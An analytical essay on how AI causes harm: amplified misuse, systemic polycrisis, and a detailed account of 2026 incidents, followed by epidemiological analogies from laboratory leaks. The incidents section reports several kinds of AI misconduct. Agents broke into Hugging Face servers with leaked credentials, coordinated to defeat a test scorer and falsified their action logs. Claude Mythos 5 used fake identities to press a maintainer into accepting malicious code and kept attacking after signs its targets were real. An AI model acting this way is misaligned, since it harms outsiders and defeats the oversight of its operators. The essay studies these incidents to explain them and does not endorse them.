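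Some operations in the September report are hard cases for the stopping test. A group whose methods match those of Russian state espionage used scheduled jobs to renew stolen access tokens and collect files from victims' cloud storage without human involvement. Its agents also checked whether security products could recognise its malware and, if so, rebuilt the malware until they couldn't. A Chinese-speaking group ran thirteen agents on a schedule to gather material from websites, and its search for software flaws continued while its members were away.

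If the police had arrested the whole Russian-speaking side of such an operation, stolen files would probably have kept arriving the next day. Renewing tokens and rebuilding malware slow the decline, so the harm could continue for longer after people stopped working than it would with a simple script. But it would still depend on what people had set up. The agents were doing what the group wanted, and Anthropic's account contains no sign that they copied themselves or adopted new goals once their owners lost interest. The operation also relied on Claude, which Anthropic could cut off. A group running an open-weight model on its own computers could not be cut off this way, and an investigator would have to find the machines.

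Bans reduce k, the harm people can do per hour, without necessarily reducing E, the effort they put in. In May 2026 Anthropic banned the operator of a service that gave researchers in unsupported countries covert access to Claude, but the operator was back within days. We should expect this when AI amplifies human harm, because the problem tends to return as long as people keep trying.

### Harm with no attacker

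In all these cases somebody wanted what the AI was doing, but other harm is a side effect that nobody wants. A company that replaces its clerks with software wants lower costs, and a social network that uses AI to choose posts wants people to keep scrolling. Together they may leave many voters unemployed and misinformed, though neither wants that.

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) argues that harm of this sort could eventually destroy a civilisation. Kasirzadeh contrasts two ways AI might do this. A decisive catastrophe is an abrupt event caused by a single superintelligence. In the standard thought experiment, someone tells such a system to make paperclips, and it seizes factories, power grids and everything else it can use. An accumulative catastrophe builds up from many smaller disruptions caused by many ordinary AI systems. These disruptions gradually weaken a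 society until a further shock causes a collapse from which it can't recover. Kasirzadeh compares this with climate change, in which many minor emissions add up to serious harm.

A superintelligence with access to every important system could push them all in the same direction at once, with nothing to hold it back. Ordinary AI systems, by contrast, directly disturb only the parts of society they touch, such as a labour market or a news feed. Those disturbances spread to other parts and make each other worse. A society can absorb many of them, but each one reduces its ability to absorb more.

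To illustrate this, Kasirzadeh imagines the world in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake videos have made sensible public debate almost impossible, and governments watch everyone. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, people who no longer trust any source of information start rioting, governments cannot coordinate, and regional conflicts grow into wars. Whoever planned the attack need not have wanted civilisation to end. In a healthier society, the same attack might have caused only a month of severe disruption.

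One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out or permanently losing its prospects. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected, citing how quickly COVID-19 spread from one region to every economy on Earth. That is a good reason to expect harm to spread faster, but it doesn't show that recovery would be impossible, and the world did largely recover from COVID-19. Another objection is that nobody could track so many interacting effects. Kasirzadeh answers that this is a reason to monitor them and look for warning signs. That seems like the right research plan, but the accumulative hypothesis will be hard to test until somebody finds reliable warning signs.

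Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, explains in more detail how the harms could worsen each other. A polycrisis is a set of crises whose interactions make the whole worse than the sum of its parts. Bales makes three claims, which he considers plausible enough to investigate but does not try to prove: AI will cause several different harms, these harms will make each other much worse, and together they may lead to an existential catastrophe. He starts from a world where people and their institutions still hold power, change is slow enough for them to follow, and there are no AI agents with an insatiable goal like making paperclips, the kind people usually have in mind when they worry about a takeover.

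Disinformation and concentrated power can make each other worse. If AI lets a few companies or governments gather wealth and power, other institutions would normally try to stop them, perhaps with laws against monopolies. Disinformation makes it harder for people to agree that there is a problem, so the concentration continues. Growing inequality then leaves more people alienated, and Bales suggests that alienated people may be easier to deceive, which would make later disinformation more damaging.

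The total harm from such a loop depends on how large each round of harm is relative to the last. If each round is half the size of the last, an initial 10 units of harm lead to another 5, then 2.5, and so on, and the total approaches 20. If each round is nine-tenths of the last, the total approaches 100. If each round is at least as large as the last, the total keeps growing until something outside the loop breaks it. Epidemiologists know this threshold as a reproduction number of 1. Bales doesn't estimate the size of these effects, and nobody seems to know which side of the threshold society is on.

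Bales also describes how harm can weaken society's response to almost anything. Governments and hospitals have limited capacity, and a series of AI-related emergencies could use it up, as COVID-19 nearly did in Britain. Rich people might do little because private hospitals and gated communities protect them from the worst. Bales acknowledges that some interactions could be helpful, since a dramatic accident might lead to better regulation, but he deliberately concentrates on futures that go badly.

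So far the disinformation part of the loop looks weak. Bales himself thinks such campaigns have probably had little effect on elections. Most of the AI-generated propaganda Anthropic found in its 2026 investigation drew little or no genuine engagement. One French advertising company used Claude to fill about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles in some 20 languages, and hardly any real readers appear to have responded. However, Anthropic caught several campaigns early, and state broadcasters with existing audiences drew more engagement. These findings concern deliberate propaganda and are weaker evidence about a slow loss of trust in everything people read.

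The stopping test gives an odd result for a polycrisis, because the harm can outlast the effort of any one person or firm. If the head of one social network resigns, somebody else takes over. If one company gives up a profitable but damaging use of AI, its competitors may take its customers. The harm would probably shrink if everyone stopped using these systems together, but nobody can arrange that. Some of the damage would also remain, since bankrupt newspapers wouldn't reopen just because the fake ones had closed.

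A polycrisis therefore doesn't fit the amplifier formula. It needs a great deal of human activity, but little or none of that activity has to be effort towards the harm. E can be zero and the harm large. It need not involve an autonomous hazard either, since every AI system in it may do just what its owner asked and none has to copy itself. The earlier formula needs another term:

total harm = m × H + A + S

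S is the systemic harm that emerges when many people use AI for their own ordinary purposes. It largely overlaps with Zwetsloot and Dafoe's structural risk. The terms also affect one another. Bales argues that a society in polycrisis would be worse at resisting an AI takeover, so S could make A larger. Similarly, police who are busy with riots have less time to investigate fraud.

An argument that sorts harms into only two categories has to put slow structural failure in one of them. Martin, in *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, counts as misuse any catastrophe that comes mainly from human decisions, so slow structural failure, which the report calls "decay", goes in the same category as war and totalitarianism. Martin judges decay highly plausible but gives it only moderate or low severity because it has no obvious path to an existential catastrophe, and presents these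 ratings as first impressions. The label "misuse" is accurate in that people made the decisions, but it suggests finding the misusers and stopping them, which would not work against millions of people who are mostly just doing their jobs. Kasirzadeh proposes something closer to financial regulation, with separate bodies watching each sector and sharing what they learn about strains building up between sectors.

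## AI systems that cause harm nobody asked for

If premise 1 is right, AI systems pursue only what people set them to pursue. Several incidents in 2026 are a good test of this because investigators have records of what people asked for, what the systems did, and much of what the systems wrote while deciding what to do.

Suppose a firm tells a courier to deliver a parcel by noon, and the courier chooses to drive along a crowded pavement to get there in time, which the firm would have forbidden. An AI agent that behaved like this would be self-directed, because it chose a harmful step that neither its makers nor its users wanted. It would not have to be conscious or wish the pedestrians ill. It would not need a lasting goal either, since the courier might keep to the road the next day if there was more time.

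If a courier's van rolls onto the pavement because its brakes fail, nobody has chosen to drive there. A case where the courier mistook the pavement for a road is harder to classify. Putting up a clear sign could test whether the mistake was honest, because a courier who had made an honest mistake would turn back, while one who cared only about the deadline would drive on. Investigators can run this kind of experiment on an AI model by restarting it from the same point with different information.

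An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake, but takes an instrumental step only because it serves some other goal. Driving on the pavement was an instrumental step. The two lead to different behaviour, because an agent can be expected to drop an instrumental step once it no longer helps with the task, but to pursue a final goal across unrelated tasks, even where it interferes with them.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

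OpenAI had given its agents a test called ExploitGym, a set of 898 exercises in breaking into software. Each exercise names a flaw in a program, and the agent has to use it to retrieve a piece of data called a flag, which proves the break-in worked. OpenAI wanted each agent to work alone.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstruct the events of July 7 to July 13 in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of advanced AI. They found that the instructions clearly told each agent to use only the named flaw and warned that it would fail if it used any other approach. Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI has not published the exact wording of the instructions.

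ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30 to 40% of the exercises have no proper solution, because the named flaw gives no way to reach the flag. According to OpenAI's technical report, no model had ever produced a correct answer to 198 of the exercises, or 22%. Most of the trouble began with these 198, which also made up 93% of the exercises that agents discussed with one another.

On the evening of July 8, one agent concluded that its exercise was impossible. It left a request for help in an internal service that OpenAI had provided only for installing software. Other agents noticed the request, and within a few hours more than 50 of them were exchanging messages. By the end of July 13, about 1,200 agents had sent over 70,000 messages and files.

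Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any exercise without using the named flaw. But some had read the research paper on ExploitGym and concluded that the automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. Most of their later work went into getting around this check. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, whereas many news reports had assumed they were trying to steal the answers. OpenAI puts more weight on the search for answers, though it agrees that many agents kept attacking when they already had the correct flag.

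The check did not exist, and OpenAI's own version of the scorer tested only the flag. The agents could therefore have submitted the answers they already had and received full marks. OpenAI notes that the attack did not improve their scores.

The attack started on July 10, when an agent found working Hugging Face login details exposed on the internet. Early the next morning, the same agent discovered a way to extract private data from the company's servers, and hundreds of other agents stopped what they were doing to join in. About 700 eventually took part. They ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, downloaded four private collections of code and obtained credentials for several of its other systems.

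OpenAI had started at least tens of thousands of agents, so only a small minority ever used the message board. But of the 533 agents that were active there before the attack, over 90% took part in it.

Investigators infer the agents' motives partly from their chain of thought, the text a model writes to work through a problem before acting. It is an imperfect guide to motives, but here it is at least explicit. One agent noted that it was using a leaked credential against an outside company, called this "arguably unauthorized", and then mentioned the goal of finding a solution. Another hesitated to run commands on Hugging Face's systems until another agent posted a message giving it permission, though no person had granted any. A few agents refused to take part, and one of them called the attack "clearly unethical".

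As far as their own text shows, the agents that joined the attack knew that the company was real and that the attack was outside their task, but they went ahead anyway. The incident is therefore a clear case of self-direction rather than a mistake about the target.

Some agents went further and neglected their own exercises, volunteering for experiments that would probably ruin their results but might show the others how the scorer worked. The agent that had started the main message board passed its notes to a newer agent with the same exercise and a larger budget, and the newer agent gave out hundreds of assignments. Agents also tried to falsify the records of their actions, apparently to deceive the automatic scorer rather than people.

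Nobody at OpenAI had assigned the agents the goal of helping this group, so it is the closest thing in the incident to a goal of their own. But it still arose from what people had done. OpenAI had trained the main model, an internal research model it never meant to release, to be persistent and to work well with other agents, and the group was working towards a passing score on ExploitGym.

#### How it ended

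The attack ended for reasons other than OpenAI noticing it. At about 01:30 on July 12, a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at once. Wijk and colleagues suspect that some outside process shut them down, but do not know which one. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on July 13 and announced the break-in on July 16. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether its own data was safe.

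Meanwhile, agents were breaking into OpenAI's own research systems. An alarm on July 19 led the company to investigate, and on July 20 OpenAI found evidence that its agents had carried out the break-in at Hugging Face. It stopped the tests, and on July 25 it stopped all use and training of the model mainly responsible.

For more than a week, the people who had started the test did not know about the break-in, let alone work towards it, while the agents kept finding new targets by themselves. An amplifier would not behave like this. The attack would probably have ended eventually even if nobody had intervened, but only because the agents depended on OpenAI's computers and had limited budgets, not because anyone had stopped trying to cause harm.

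#### The limits of the inquiry

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI set the dates they could cover and could remove non-public information from their report, but they say the report discloses any removal that was important to their conclusions. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. Their agreement did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

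The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long, so they gave much of the reading to AI assistants. These ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available OpenAI model that had also run about 5% of the agents in the attack. The assistants made errors that the investigators did not catch for some time, and often adopted the point of view of the agents they were reading about. The investigators found no sign that the assistants had lied to them, but were not confident that they would have noticed.

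The counts are therefore approximate, and the account of the agents' motives may be too charitable. The break-in is much more certain. OpenAI and Hugging Face investigated separately at first, then discovered they had found the same stolen credentials.

OpenAI's technical report contains some evidence of a wider pattern. In May 2026 an agent in training was working on a spreadsheet exercise that referred to files on the internet, which it could not reach. It tried and failed to get at them by breaking through an internal service. A few days later another agent left a note asking whether anybody had a file it needed, and others soon began leaving notes of their own. Techdirt describes OpenAI agents that took over an old German-language wiki to collaborate on their tasks, and made some edits under a name almost identical to its administrator's. These cases did far less damage than the break-in,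 but the spreadsheet exercise shows that an agent can try to attack a system without being told to, even when its task has nothing to do with hacking.

### Claude Mythos 5 and the software maintainer

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, had a similar experience in the same month. It ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models, asking each agent to complete a challenge such as finding a protected piece of data in a simulated network. AISI gave the agents internet access so they could download tools, and switched off the filters that developers use to block cyberattacks.

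UK AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 actions that went beyond the limits of the test, spread across 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five.

In the most serious run, the agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project, which is software whose code anyone can read and offer to change. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. The agent also sent messages and files to real people to try to get them, or their AI coding tools, to run harmful code. AISI ended all the runs within an hour of its first alarm and has found no resulting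 harm. But it acknowledges that several cases came close to causing harm, and that avoiding it depended on somebody being watchful.

Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone or forbidden it to do so, because AISI had not thought a prohibition necessary for models trained to behave well. In some runs, a faulty prompt also misled the agent into believing that it could not solve the exercise by permitted means. This explains only part of what happened, since the agent also targeted outsiders in runs where it had the instructions it needed.

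It is less clear whether the agent was treating the maintainer as a real person. If it believed the whole internet was part of the exercise, its attack was closer to the courier's honest mistake. AISI replayed the situation in a simulation to investigate this. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model often wrote that its targets were simulated, and gave invalid reasons for thinking so.

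Järviniemi and colleagues also asked the model directly about the situations it was in. It often attacked even in situations where it answered that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies, though the problem was especially pronounced in Mythos 5.

One unavoidable weakness of the replays is that the targets really were simulated, and the model may have noticed. But if it had, it should also have answered that nobody would be harmed, and often it did not. It is more likely that the text about simulations did not decide whether the model attacked. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model has written that it is only in a test.

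### Anthropic's four misconfigured tests

Anthropic found four more incidents in its own records. In each, Claude had a hacking exercise with a fictional target and an assurance that it had no access to the internet. The assurance was false, because someone had configured the test wrongly and left the connection open. One outside company had built all four tests, and none of the prompts specified which systems Claude was allowed to attack. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes what happened next:

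| Model | What it did | How it treated signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, which 15 systems installed, and used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database | Wrote repeatedly that it was in a simulation |
| An internal research model | Broke into the accounts of unrelated outsiders | Decided that it was on a copy of the entire internet, then recognised its error and stopped |
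| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target, copied user data and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real, but assumed that it belonged to the exercise |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outsiders' systems after it was unable to abort its task | Anthropic has not yet examined this in depth |

Anthropic disclosed the first three incidents in July and described them as closer to operational failures, because Claude seemed to believe it was attacking simulated targets. In September it withdrew that explanation, writing that it should not have relied on Claude's own statements to make such strong claims about what Claude believed.

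It had changed its mind partly because of experiments much like the one with the courier and the sign. Researchers restarted each model from a point in the original record and changed the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer to Mythos 5 that the internet was real, the model mentioned possible harm more often but kept attacking about as much as before. It stopped attacking only when the evidence was unambiguous.

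The researchers also showed individual pieces of the evidence to fresh copies of Mythos 5, without the history of the task. These copies were much more likely to recognise the evidence as signs of a real system. The model was evidently able to recognise such signs, but was worse at it when it had a task to finish. Anthropic calls this "biased reasoning". It also identifies a second fault, recklessness, which is a readiness to keep working on a task even when this could do harm.

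Opus 4.7, by contrast, went ahead much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. So its attack looks more like a careless mistake about whom it was supposed to attack, since it almost never checked. The internal research model deserves less credit for stopping than the table suggests, because it carried on in most of the reruns and may have stopped the first time by chance.

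These four cases are weaker evidence of self-direction than the break-in at Hugging Face, because people had asked Claude to attack something and had wrongly told it that it was offline. The Mythos 5 case is the strongest of the four, because an agent that keeps attacking after fairly clear evidence that its victims are real is doing more than misreading its instructions, even if it would eventually have stopped.

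It is hard to say how often this happens. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious. That is somewhat reassuring, but dividing by the total would understate the rate among agents able to attack an outside company, since those without an internet connection can't. A first scan found 9.2 million transcripts with possible signs of internet access, and many of those agents may have had easy tasks that gave them no reason to attack anybody.

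In a simulated exercise designed to provoke severely harmful actions, with no permitted solution, Mythos 5 took such an action about 80% of the time. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. OpenAI repeated ExploitGym with the instructions and software that surround its models in ordinary products, and found that attacks on its infrastructure could become more than 100 times rarer. This kind of self-directed harm therefore seems to be common under a few unusual conditions and rare elsewhere. It would become more common if more people gave capable agents very hard tasks, large budgets and little supervision.

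### The objection to "rogue"

The word "rogue" suggests a servant who rebels, and Techdirt and other critics think it is misleading when applied to software. Their complaint could naturally be extended to say that the agents were, if anything, obedient. On this view, people gave the agents a badly designed task and left them a way to cheat, and the agents did what they could to complete it. The programmer Simon Willison found the attacks in AISI's test "entirely unsurprising", given that AISI had connected the agents to the internet and turned off the filters.

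OpenAI's training history strengthens this objection. One agent in training had to recreate a program without seeing the original. It found a way to access the original, copied it and received a high score, which made the model more likely to do similar things later. OpenAI found that this sort of cheating had become more frequent over the training runs behind the incident. Similarly, bank staff who are paid for each new account may open accounts that customers never asked for, and they are doing what the bank rewarded rather than rebelling against it.

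But the bank did not want the false accounts, any more than OpenAI wanted the break-in. The cheating made ExploitGym a worse measure of how well the models could use particular flaws. AISI wanted to measure skill in a simulated network and did not want a volunteer programmer deceived. Someone who lets a dog loose beside a field of sheep should not be surprised if it kills some, and may well be to blame, but did not intend the deaths. Willison's point therefore bears on responsibility, but everyone involved in these tests would have prevented the harm if they had seen it coming.

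Badly set tasks also explain only part of this behavior. Impossible exercises clearly drove many of the agents at OpenAI to look for other routes, but their instructions prohibited them, and the agents discussed the prohibition at length. Some agents read the same message board and declined to join the attack. Some of AISI's agents could have solved their exercise properly. The tasks made harmful steps tempting, but the systems differed in whether they took them.

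The critics are right, however, that none of these cases shows a system with a lasting goal of its own. Anthropic found no sign that Claude was pursuing anything beyond the exercise or that it tried to avoid oversight. Even when Mythos 5 looked for cryptocurrency, it did so to pay for a phone number, which it needed to register an email address for the exercise.

The agents at OpenAI come closer, because their shared project outlasted some of the agents that worked on it. On July 19, agents running a different model used material left by earlier agents to regain control of an internal system. An aim can evidently persist in notes even if no single agent holds it for long. But the project had grown out of the test, and nobody has shown that any agent would have continued it after being given unrelated work. Wijk and colleagues could not test this because OpenAI had already cut off access to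 the main model when they arrived.

This evidence therefore does not refute premise 1 as a claim about AI systems' final goals. But premise 3 depends on premise 1 as a claim about what AI systems do, and that claim is false, because agents repeatedly chose harmful steps that nobody had told them to take. Showing that a system has goals of its own would require a different kind of evidence, such as the system pursuing a goal nobody had assigned across many unrelated tasks, including some where doing so lowered its score.

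## How pathogen assessment handles a hazard that spreads by itself

Premise 1 is true of every virus, since a virus has no goals of its own. Premise 3 can still be false, because a virus that someone carelessly releases can go on infecting people long after that person has stopped doing anything. Biosafety specialists have dealt with such hazards for decades and assess them differently from poisons.

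To assess a poison, a specialist works out how much escaped, how many people received each dose, and how likely that dose is to make somebody ill. If a leak exposes 10,000 people to a dose that sickens one in a hundred, about 100 people will fall ill. A smaller leak will harm fewer people, and new exposures stop once the poison has dispersed. With a contagious germ, the size of the leak may hardly matter, because one infected laboratory worker riding the bus home can start an outbreak. The assessor needs to know how many people that worker will infect, and how many each of them will infect in turn.

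Some pathogens can be assessed much like poisons. Anthrax bacteria multiply inside the body, but people who have inhaled them do not pass the disease on, so *Quantitative Models of the Dose-Response and Time Course of Inhalational Anthrax* can study the disease in terms of the dose inhaled. It describes a mill whose workers probably breathed in hundreds of spores a day without one documented infection. An analysis of that mill proposed a threshold of 600 spores, below which healthy people should not fall ill, though the workers may have been immune. For a contagious germ, such a threshold would help predict only the first cases, not the infections passed on from them.

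### Sverdlovsk in 1979 and influenza in 1977

*Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* (Dhawan, Pan-ngum and colleagues, 2026) lists 70 reported laboratory leaks since 1901 and examines seven well-known outbreaks closely. Two of the seven show the difference between the two kinds of hazard.

In early April 1979, someone at a military facility in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk removed a clogged filter from an exhaust vent and did not replace it. The machines ran for several hours, and anthrax spores drifted over a ceramics factory and a nearby town. Soviet officials reported 96 cases and 66 deaths. *Syndromic Surveillance for Influenzalike Illness in Ambulatory Care Setting* gives 77 confirmed cases of inhaled anthrax and 68 deaths, while some witnesses spoke of about 105 deaths. The true number is unknown because the KGB reportedly destroyed most of the hospital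 records. The authorities blamed contaminated meat, and Boris Yeltsin admitted the accident only thirteen years later.

Most of the patients lived or worked within four kilometres of the facility. People fell ill about ten days after the release on average, and some only after six weeks. They had all breathed in spores from the same leak, though the delays may have made the outbreak look like an epidemic passing from person to person. The illness could not spread to anyone who had not been exposed to the spores.

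The H1N1 subtype of influenza disappeared from people in 1957, and scientists found it again in north-east China in May 1977. It spread through China, the Soviet Union and Hong Kong, and then quickly around the world. Nobody has a reliable count of the cases. People under 21 mostly had mild infections, and the additional deaths were largely among older people. A commonly quoted figure is 700,000 deaths worldwide, but Dhawan and colleagues note that estimates vary widely. Descendants of the virus circulated until a new H1N1 strain displaced them in 2009, so it kept infecting people for more than thirty years without anyone releasing it again.

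How it got out is less certain. Influenza genes change as the virus spreads, yet the 1977 virus was almost identical to samples from around 1950. *The Growing Phenomenon of ‘Frozen’ Virus Genome Sequences* infers that somebody had stored it and that it most likely got out through a laboratory accident or a live-vaccine trial. Many of the 1977 samples were sensitive to temperature, a trait typical of the weakened viruses in live influenza vaccines. Others were not, which could mean that the virus escaped while scientists were still developing a vaccine.

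In 1976 an outbreak of H1N1 at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, revived interest in H1N1 vaccines. According to *Influenza Pandemic Periodicity, Virus Recycling, and the Art of Risk Assessment*, experts at a World Health Organization (WHO) meeting that April urged extreme caution because they had heard that several investigators planned to make live vaccines from the New Jersey strains. The old virus spread around the world about a year later.

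Chinese and Soviet virologists denied that the 1977 flu strain came from a laboratory. Others suggested that it had survived unchanged in some animal, and a 2006 paper seemed to find a similar virus in the meltwater of Siberian lakes that migratory birds visit. Two years later, critics showed that the meltwater virus had come from a laboratory. Most specialists now accept that people released the 1977 strain, but nobody has identified the institution. Whether the mistake was a laboratory accident or a badly planned vaccine trial matters for blame but, as with a computer worm, not for how the virus spread afterwards.

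### The reproduction number

The reproduction number, R, is the average number of people one infected person infects. The generation time is the average time between a person's infection and the infections that person causes. R determines how much an outbreak grows in each generation, and the generation time determines how long each generation takes. If R is 1.5 and the generation time is three days, roughly that of influenza, cases grow about 58-fold in a month. With the same R and a generation time of ten days, they grow about threefold.

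R depends on how people live and who is already immune, as well as on the germ. If an infected person would pass a virus to 1.8 others in a population with no immunity, and half the population is immune, R is 0.9. In 1957 most people had already been exposed to H1N1. By 1977 nobody under 20 had been, so the same virus, kept in a freezer in between, had become much more dangerous.

#### Below one

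When R is below 1, each generation of cases is on average smaller than the last. One introduced case leads to R further cases, those lead to R² more, and so on. The average total, including the first case, is

1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1 ÷ (1 − R)

An introduction causes an average of 2 cases at R = 0.5, 10 at R = 0.9 and 100 at R = 0.99. Most introductions cause fewer, because a few long chains of infection raise the average.

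The total number of cases is still proportional to the number of introductions. If careless laboratories release a germ twenty times a year and its R is 0.9, they will cause about 200 cases a year. Halving the releases would halve the cases. The germ copies itself, but it behaves as an amplifier with a multiplier of 10. If the releases stop, the outbreaks die out, though perhaps slowly. At R = 0.99 and three days per generation, the number of new cases would take about seven months to fall by half.

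In the polio vaccine accident of 1955, the virus spread from person to person, but the visible harm faded soon after the vaccinations stopped. Cutter Laboratories in California had failed to kill all the virus in some batches of its vaccine, and about 120,000 doses contained live virus. It paralysed 164 people and killed 10. The victims included relatives and neighbours of vaccinated children. But Dhawan and colleagues report that the virus spread little beyond households, and cases fell sharply within weeks of the vaccine's withdrawal on April 27. Polio usually causes no paralysis, so the virus may have travelled further than anyone noticed.

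#### Above one

When R is above 1, the sum is no longer finite, and an outbreak can grow without new introductions. Real outbreaks eventually stop growing because R falls as people become immune or change their behaviour. But by then, most victims may be connected to the original release only through a long chain of other victims. Premise 3 fails for such a germ, and it would also fail for an AI model if each running copy led on average to more than one other.

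An R above 1 does not guarantee an outbreak, because the first infected person may happen to infect nobody. The chance that an introduction dies out also depends on how the number of new infections varies from person to person. A simple assumption is that this number follows a geometric distribution, in which infecting nobody is the most likely result and each higher number is less likely than the one before by a constant factor.

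Let q be the probability that a chain starting from one case eventually dies out. It dies out if the first person infects nobody, or if every chain that this person starts also dies out. If the first person infects n people, that happens with probability qⁿ. Averaging qⁿ over the geometric distribution gives

q = 1 ÷ (1 + R − Rq)

which rearranges to (Rq − 1)(q − 1) = 0. One solution is q = 1, certain extinction, and this is the correct one when R is 1 or less. When R is above 1, the correct solution is q = 1 ÷ R.

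At R = 1.5, then, a single introduction dies out two times in three. Ten separate introductions all die out with probability (2/3)¹⁰, or about 2%, which leaves a 98% chance that at least one takes off. Halving the introductions to five reduces that chance only to 87%. Below the threshold, halving the introductions would have halved the harm. Above it, prevention has to be nearly perfect to help much, and after an outbreak has taken off, preventing further introductions hardly helps at all. (Ecologists have the same problem with weeds and pests, where they call the size and frequency of introductions propagule pressure.)

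#### Uneven spread

Two germs with the same R can have very different chances of starting an outbreak. If half of all infected people infect one other person and half infect two, R is 1.5 and no chain of infection dies out, because everybody infects somebody. If nine people in ten infect nobody and the tenth infects fifteen, R is still 1.5, but nine introductions in ten end with the first case.

*Superspreading and the effect of individual variation on disease emergence* (Lloyd-Smith, Schreiber and colleagues, 2005) examined how unevenly diseases spread, using a number k that is smaller when a few people cause more of the infections. For the 2003 Singapore outbreak of SARS, a severe lung disease, the paper estimated a k of about 0.16, compared with 1 for a geometric distribution, meaning that most patients infected nobody while a few infected many.

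With that k and an R of 1.5, a single introduction dies out about 90% of the time, compared with 67% under the geometric assumption. The chance that at least one of ten introductions keeps spreading falls from 98% to about 66%. Lloyd-Smith and colleagues also found that the outbreaks that survive grow faster when spread is uneven, since a chain usually survives by reaching somebody who infects many people. A few harmless escapes of a germ that spreads this unevenly are therefore weak evidence that the next one will be harmless. SARS escaped from laboratories in Singapore, Taiwan and Beijing in 2003 and 2004 without starting another worldwide outbreak, but quick isolation of patients and luck may both have helped prevent one.

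### Biosafety risk groups

Laboratories rarely know R precisely for the germs they handle, so they use a rougher system that sorts germs into four risk groups. The third edition of WHO's *Laboratory Biosafety Manual* (2004) separates the risk to an individual from the risk to the community. Group 1 germs are unlikely to cause disease, and group 2 germs can cause disease but are unlikely to be a serious hazard. Group 3 germs usually cause serious disease but do not ordinarily spread between people. Group 4 germs also usually cause serious disease, but they spread readily between people, and there is usually no effective treatment. Much of the difference between the top two groups is therefore how easily the germs spread.

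The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) has a similar scale in its guidelines for genetic research, but puts more weight on whether doctors can prevent or treat the disease. It places Ebola in group 4, and the anthrax bacterium and ordinary seasonal influenza in group 2. Group 3 includes the 1918 pandemic influenza virus and H2N2, the ordinary influenza that circulated from 1957 to 1968. H2N2 is more dangerous now because people born since 1968 have never been exposed to it.

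A single scale from 1 to 4 loses information about how easily a germ spreads. Anthrax, which barely spreads between people, is in the same group as seasonal influenza, which infects a large part of the world every year. NIH describes group 3 as a low risk to the community, yet the group includes the virus that caused the 1918 pandemic. The groups help a laboratory decide how carefully to handle a germ, but they are a poor guide to how many people an escape could harm. In August 2026, NIH proposed a new biosafety policy to replace the guidelines, which would move the risk groups into separate supporting materials (NIH, *Request for Comment*, 2026).

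### Estimating the loss from a laboratory escape

The sharpest dispute about such numbers concerns gain-of-function research, in which scientists give a germ new or stronger properties, such as the ability to spread more easily. Supporters hope to learn which natural viruses might cause the next pandemic and to prepare vaccines. Critics worry most about what Klotz and Sylvester (2014), in *The Consequences of a Lab Escape of a Potential Pandemic Pathogen*, call potential pandemic pathogens. These could be very contagious and very deadly, and they are not currently present in people, so few people would be immune.

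Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby made the best-known estimate of the danger in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (2014) by multiplying three quantities. From US records, they put the chance that somebody in a high-containment laboratory would catch the germ at about 0.2% per laboratory per year. They put the chance that one such infection would spread around the world at 5 to 60%, which gives each laboratory a roughly 0.01 to 0.1% chance of starting a pandemic in a given year. The third quantity was the number of people the pandemic would kill, which they estimated at between 2 million and 1.4 billion.

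*Gain-of-Function Research* gives the result as 2,000 to 1.4 million expected deaths for each year that one laboratory does the work. The lower figure combines the smallest death toll with the highest probability. Using the lowest probability instead would give 200. "Expected" means an average over many imagined years. Nearly all of those years would pass without a death, but the average is large because a rare escape could kill so many people.

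The range of 5 to 60% is plausible given the extinction calculation. At R = 1.5, a single infection has a 33% chance of starting a sustained outbreak under the geometric assumption, and about a 10% chance if the virus spreads as unevenly as SARS. The infection rate is easier to dispute. Ron Fouchier, a Dutch virologist whose experiments with H5N1 bird flu had helped start the controversy, used the same data but argued that his laboratory's special precautions made an escape far less likely. He concluded that such work would cause a pandemic about once in 33 billion years, whereas Lipsitch and Inglesby's figures imply one in every 1,000 to 10,000 years of work by a single laboratory.

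Fouchier was right that an average over many laboratories may overstate the danger in an unusually careful one. But an estimate of 33 billion years can only come from multiplying several small probabilities, which is valid only if the precautions fail independently. Suppose three safeguards each fail once in a thousand times. If the failures are unrelated, all three fail together once in a billion times. But if a single mistake can defeat all three, and somebody makes it once in 10,000 times, they fail together at least once in 10,000 times.

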